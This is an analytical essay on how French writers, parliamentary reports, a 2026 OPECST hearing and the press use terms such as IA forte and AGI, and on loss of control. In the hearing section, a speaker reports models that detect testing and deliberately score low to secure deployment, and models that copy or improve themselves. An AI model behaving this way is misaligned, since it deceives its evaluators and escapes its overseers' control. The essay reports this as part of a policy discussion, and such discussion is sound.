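1. AGI is *IA forte*.
2. *IA forte* is conscious.
3. No machine is conscious.
4. So AGI is fiction, and so is loss of control over it.

The first line has plenty of support. The Revue politique introduced an interview with Andler by asking whether *l'IA forte* was at our door and answered that he doubted it, although his own term is *intelligence générale artificielle*. Many people also follow the second line and use *IA forte* for a machine with a mind. Problems arise when the term has to keep one meaning throughout.

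| Meaning of *IA forte* | "AGI is *IA forte*" | "*IA forte* is conscious" |
|---|---|---|
| A machine with the full range of human abilities | True, if AGI means human-level ability | Needs an argument |
| A conscious machine | Needs an argument | True by definition |
| Searle's thesis | Confuses a machine with a claim | A claim can't be conscious |

No row makes both premises true by definition. The argument seems to work because the reader accepts the first premise as a claim about ability and the second as a claim about consciousness. Definitions like Quebec's, which combine range with self-understanding, make this change of meaning easy to miss.

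The third premise is also open to doubt. Searle would have accepted at most that running a program isn't enough to make a machine conscious. Giraud goes on to ask whether language models have structural features that neuroscientists associate with consciousness. In *IA quelqu'un ?*, Hecht (2026) asks scientists and philosophers whether machines could be conscious, and treats the question as open. The book begins with Blake Lemoine, the engineer who thought in 2022 that he had seen signs of a mind in a Google system and lost his job.

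### A better version, and a reply

A defender can drop the term *IA forte* and argue directly about what machines can do: some human cognitive work requires conscious understanding, and no machine can have conscious understanding, so no machine can do all human cognitive work. This argument is valid, and its terms keep the same meaning throughout.

Andler and Khamassi provide material for its first premise, though they don't draw this conclusion. They recount that early AI researchers set aside consciousness, understanding, emotion and the sense of being the author of one's actions. They write that these seem to be part of human cognition, and that it is very hard to conceive of cognition without them. A defender could add one of their examples about common sense, the question of whether a man of 1.90 metres and 120 kilograms can carry a solid wooden table for eight by himself, with a pot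 holding ten litres of water on top. Adding up the weights isn't enough to answer it, because one also has to see that a long table held in the middle will tip and spill the water, which people know from having carried things. Perhaps a great deal of general ability depends on seeing what is important in a situation, and perhaps only a being that lives through situations can do this reliably. Michel Bitbol, whom Anselin wishes Giraud had discussed, similarly stresses that cognition is rooted in a living body.

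The reply is that this describes how people do the work, and a machine may do it differently. People think consciously about chess, but chess programs beat them without, as far as anyone knows, experiencing anything. Andler and Khamassi themselves propose to remedy the lack of common sense by letting robots act on objects and learn what happens. A robot would need a body and a great deal of practice for this, but nothing in their account requires it to experience anything.

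The defender therefore has to name a task that can't be done without consciousness. If a machine later does it, the defender must conclude either that the machine is conscious or that the task didn't need consciousness. The defender could instead say that the machine only imitates the work. But if AGI is defined by ability, imitation that produces the same theorem or business plan is enough, so the argument would no longer show any limit on what machines can do. Giraud accuses some defenders of human uniqueness of retreating in this way, from the bold claim that a machine will never perform some task to a vague difference that no performance could disprove.

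Even if the defender is right that some part of human work will always be closed to machines, we could still lose control of them. Andler and Khamassi imagine an *intelligence étrange* ("strange intelligence"), neither equal nor superior to human intelligence as a whole, that far exceeds today's systems in some respects. It would escape our control because we wouldn't understand how it worked or what resources it drew on. They suggest that language models may already be one form of it, but they think fears that such systems will enslave or exterminate humanity are exaggerated. They go on to question whether a machine could have original autonomy. Knowing whether it is conscious wouldn't settle that question.

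## How policy documents and the press use the terms

Nobody used the term *IA forte* in a French parliamentary hearing on AI in April 2026, which lasted nearly three hours. Two speakers each mentioned general AI by name once, both in French. *IA forte* had been prominent not long before. Laurent Alexandre's popular book *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The war of intelligences", 2017) used it for conscious machines, and in 2022 a training sheet for teachers from Inria, the French national research institute for digital science, still described all existing AI as *faible*. One hearing isn't enough to date the change precisely, and other speakers might have chosen other words.

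### From 2017 to 2024

The same year Alexandre's book appeared, a deputy and a senator, de Ganay and Gillot (2017), published the report *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For an artificial intelligence that is mastered, useful and demystified"). They wrote it for OPECST, the French parliament's joint office for assessing science and technology.

*Maîtrisée* is hard to translate because *maîtriser* can mean learning to use something well, as with a tool, or keeping it under control, as with a fire. Writers on alignment need to separate these meanings, because a company may be very good at using a system that it couldn't stop. In its summary of the report, OPECST (2017) asked about opportunities and risks, the position of France and Europe in a world race, the roles of public and private research, and the principles that should govern the technology. Legislators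 can discuss all of these without a term for artificial general intelligence, which doesn't exist yet.

The mathematician Cédric Villani, then a deputy, led the government's next major report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* ("Giving meaning to artificial intelligence", 2018). Its introduction treats AI less as a well-defined field of research than as a programme to understand and reproduce human cognition. *Intelligence artificielle* in this sense includes much of what other writers call *IA forte*, as it did in one of the two ambitions Boss and Longeart described in 1993.

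By March 2024 the emphasis had moved from reproducing cognition to using tools. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot chaired the French government's Artificial Intelligence Commission, whose members included LeCun and Julia. The English version of its report, *AI* (2024), begins its introduction with headings stating that AI dates back to the 1950s and covers "a range of digital tools that are already ubiquitous in our society".

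Pause IA, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, accused the commission of ignoring research on AI safety and of choosing language that played down the risks. The headings give some support to the complaint about language. Both statements are true, but a reader who thinks of AI as old and familiar will find it harder to see why anyone worries about losing control of it. Spam filters are everywhere, but safety researchers aren't worried about them. However, in the next heading the commission calls generative AI a major turning point, so it did not present the technology only as a continuation of what came before.

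OPECST returned to the subject in November 2024 with a report by Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024), *Les nouveaux développements de l’intelligence artificielle* ("New developments in artificial intelligence"). In the summary, OPECST said the subject feeds "angoisses irrationnelles" (irrational anxieties) as much as excessive expectations, and called for "maîtrise démocratique" (democratic control). "Irrational" is a stronger word than "exaggerated" because it criticises the people who are anxious as well as their estimate of the danger.

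### The hearing of April 2026

OPECST's transcript *Où va l'IA* (2026) ("Where is AI going?") records researchers, officials and politicians talking without being asked to define their terms. They use many English expressions, including "world models", "shadow AI" and "kill switch", but not "AGI".

| English idea | Words in the hearing | Speaker and subject |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | *Intelligence artificielle générale* | Alexandre Sabatou, deputy: what Bengio thought might come very soon |
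| AGI | *Intelligence générale artificielle* | Daniel Andler, philosopher: what many people think is coming |
| AI in general | *L'intelligence artificielle en général* | Andler: the whole field, which he wants researchers to understand better |
| General-purpose models | *Modèles généralistes* | Patrick Pérez, head of the AI laboratory Kyutai: large models that already exist |
| Frontier AI | *IA d'avant-garde* | Arthur Grimonpont of CeSIA: a European investment initiative |
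| Loss of control | *Perte de contrôle* | Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria: one of the questions that AI agents raise |
| Safety and security | *La sûreté et la sécurité* | Raja Chatila, roboticist: the work that Grimonpont was to present |

Andler uses both phrases in the same closing speech, and his word order distinguishes the possible future machine from the field of research.

*IA d'avant-garde* translates "frontier AI" better than *IA de pointe* in that it keeps some of the sense of movement in "frontier", because an *avant-garde* was originally the part of an army that marched ahead of the rest. But it may make people think of experimental art.

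Sabatou mentioned AGI when he asked whether progress would slow down. He recalled that in the hearings for the 2024 report, LeCun had compared AI research to digging that would eventually hit a layer of granite, while Bengio had thought that *l'intelligence artificielle générale* might arrive very quickly. So the idea had come up in parliament by 2024, though the wording is from Sabatou's recollection two years later.

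In the discussion that followed, speakers took up the granite but not the other term. One of them, Laurent Simon, a computer scientist who works on formal reasoning, planned to combine it with language models. Andler doubted this plan and said that some layers of granite have never been pierced, either because human minds are limited or because it wasn't worth the trouble. Pérez, who had said earlier that language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields in a year, hoped that innovations would let researchers get through the granite. Nobody said whether human-level AI lay above the granite or below it. Whether a prediction that progress will slow contradicts a prediction of AGI depends on how much more progress AGI requires, which in turn depends on how AGI is defined.

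#### A different word for breadth

Jean Ponce, a professor of computer science and one of the speakers, used another word for breadth. He called the largest models *généralistes* and explained that a single model can do unrelated tasks, "comme le ferait d'ailleurs un humain" (as a human would, for that matter). He considered this versatility one of the revolutions of contemporary AI.

Ponce's description would nearly meet the ISO/IEC definition of AGI, but he was describing products already in use. *Généraliste* is also the everyday French word for a family doctor, who treats a wide range of complaints and sends difficult cases to specialists. It therefore suggests breadth without implying that the model equals the best human in every field. The AI Act's phrase *à usage général* has a similar meaning, but Grimonpont said *généralistes* even when going through the risks that the Act calls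 systemic.

Other adjectives divided AI by technique or use. Françoise Soulié of Hub France IA, an industry association, said that 80% of the AI in production was *prédictive*, not *générative*. Speakers also mentioned *IA agentique* (systems that act through agents), *IA physique* (robotics), *IA embarquée* (AI that runs on the device itself) and *IA frugale* (AI that needs little data or energy). An official deciding what to fund can use these categories. *Faible* would cover nearly all of them, which may be part of why nobody needed it.

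#### Simulated reasoning

The old contrast between a real mind and a simulated one did come up, but only about reasoning. Chatila said that so-called reasoning models create only a kind of illusion of reasoning. Simon compared their output to a novel in which a character tries to explain his thoughts. He considered the result more accurate but not, strictly speaking, reasoning, and a system can reach a correct conclusion by false steps.

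This is close to what *IA faible* meant in the textbooks, where a machine acts as if it were intelligent. But Simon, unlike Searle, required reasoning to rest on formal methods that have the force of mathematical proof. People arguing about politics or choosing a flat would often fail that test too. Discussing the models' errors, Ponce remarked that we are sometimes much more demanding with them than we would be with humans.

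The word chosen for the process does not limit the results either. Gerbeau reported that AI had gone from the level of a mathematics student to researcher level in a year, and that some colleagues could now finish proofs in hours that would have taken them weeks. Stéphane Piednoir, the senator chairing, wondered whether AI might help settle very old conjectures. The following month, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture.

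#### Losing control of a "stupid" machine

Grimonpont argued that loss of control should be taken seriously, without mentioning AGI. He described models that recognise when they are being tested and deliberately do badly if they judge that a high score might stop the developer from deploying them. He also mentioned models that copy or improve themselves, and said that researchers had begun to observe such behaviour, at least under experimental conditions. These experiments concern existing systems, so even someone who rejects AGI as science fiction has to address them.

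A short exchange near the end shows how easily the adjective "stupide" can blur the issue. Piednoir recalled a video mentioned when OPECST presented its 2024 report, *L'horreur existentielle de l'usine à trombones* ("The existential horror of the paperclip factory"). Grimonpont pointed out CeSIA had co-produced it. Chatila said it showed what "une IA stupide" could produce, and Piednoir agreed it was a caricature.

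In the thought experiment behind the title, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Its goal is stupid by human standards, but the machine is dangerous because it is extremely good at planning and engineering. *Stupide*, like *faible*, can be misread as "not very capable", and a listener who reads it that way will conclude that better AI would solve the problem, which is the opposite of what the story is meant to teach.

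Corinne Narassiguin, a senator who co-wrote the 2024 report, sounded more worried when she summed up the discussion. She said that existential risks were still very much present and that people had rather neglected them in favour of shorter-term ones. Her view contrasts with the talk of "irrational anxieties" and partly concedes the kind of complaint that Pause IA had made.

Andler was concerned about the effect of predicting general AI. He told the hearing that many people think it is coming and that we have to get used to it. He asked his listeners to imagine an inventor who makes perfect artificial legs and needs customers, and asked whether it would be reasonable to create those customers by amputating people's legs. His alternative was *intelligence augmentée*, AI that increases what people can do individually and together. This is a proposal about what to build, so it doesn't show that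 general AI won't arrive. A government could support it while also preparing in case others build general AI.

### A Swiss army knife that can do everything

Later the same month, senators Michallet and Garnier (2026) published *L'entreprise 5.0* ("Enterprise 5.0"), a report on AI in business. It calls AI a "couteau suisse numérique" (a digital Swiss army knife) that is "capable de tout faire" (able to do everything). Taken literally, that goes beyond even Quebec's definition of *intelligence artificielle générale*. The examples that follow are more modest: writing a text, generating an image, composing music, designing a marketing plan and writing code.

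The Swiss army knife is a more favourable image than Julia's toolbox of specialised tools because it puts the tools in one object. But its maker decides in advance which blades to include, whereas people keep finding uses for a language model that its developers didn't plan.

Michallet and Garnier also compare AI's reach to that of the steam engine, electricity and the personal computer. They call it an "innovation technologique de rupture", a technological innovation that breaks with the past. English speakers often translate *technologie de rupture* as "disruptive technology", which they also use for much smaller changes, such as a new way to book a taxi. The comparison with the steam engine brings the French phrase close to "transformative AI", and a translation that used "disruptive" without the comparison would lose that sense of scale.

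The two senators insist that AI must remain a tool, not become an end in itself. They are setting a rule for people, that companies should put employees first, and it would apply equally to a very capable system. Readers could easily mistake this for a reassurance that AI is only a tool and can't act by itself, but the senators' own introduction mentions a 2024 publication by the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a think tank, on possible futures for France in 2040. In it, AI systems interact with one another without human intervention and call on people only when necessary.

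### What the press calls it

French publications don't agree on a term either. In 2025 and 2026, *Dans les algorithmes*, a site about technology and society, used IAG, while the technology site *Journal du Geek* used AGI. *Atlantico*, a general news site, wrote *IA générale*, and the programmers' site *Developpez* gave the French and English terms together. These examples don't show how common each term is.

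Counting how often each term is used would be difficult. A search for IAG also finds articles about generative AI, and a search for AGI misses articles that use the French term. A search for *IA forte* also finds phrases such as *une start-up d'IA forte de 200 salariés* ("an AI start-up with 200 employees"), because *fort de* is a common French idiom for "with" or "boasting". Someone would have to read a sample of the results to find out what share were about human-level machines, and then check further to separate those from articles about conscious machines.

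*Robots vs algorithmes*, a 2022 article in the journal Réseaux by the sociologists Maxime Crépel and Dominique Cardon, contrasts prophecies about robots with criticism of algorithms in media coverage. This distinction is about how journalists imagine and judge the technology, so it can't settle whether *IA générale* has overtaken *IA forte*. It does suggest reading the surrounding article as well as the label, since a prophecy and a complaint about a recommendation system may both use *IA* alone.

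The choice of term began to matter more in September 2026, when OpenAI's president said that AGI had been reached. Journalists who write *AGI* or *intelligence artificielle générale* report a claim about ability, but readers of Alexandre's book may take *IA forte* to mean that OpenAI has announced a conscious machine.

The announcement also affects teachers who learned from Inria's sheet that all existing AI is *faible*. In 2022 they could repeat this without explaining the term, but a pupil who asks whether the news proves the lesson wrong needs to know what they meant. If they mean that each system is limited to particular tasks, the generalist models Ponce describes already make the lesson out of date, whether or not OpenAI's president is right about AGI. If they mean that no existing system has a mind, a claim about AGI gives them no reason to change the lesson.
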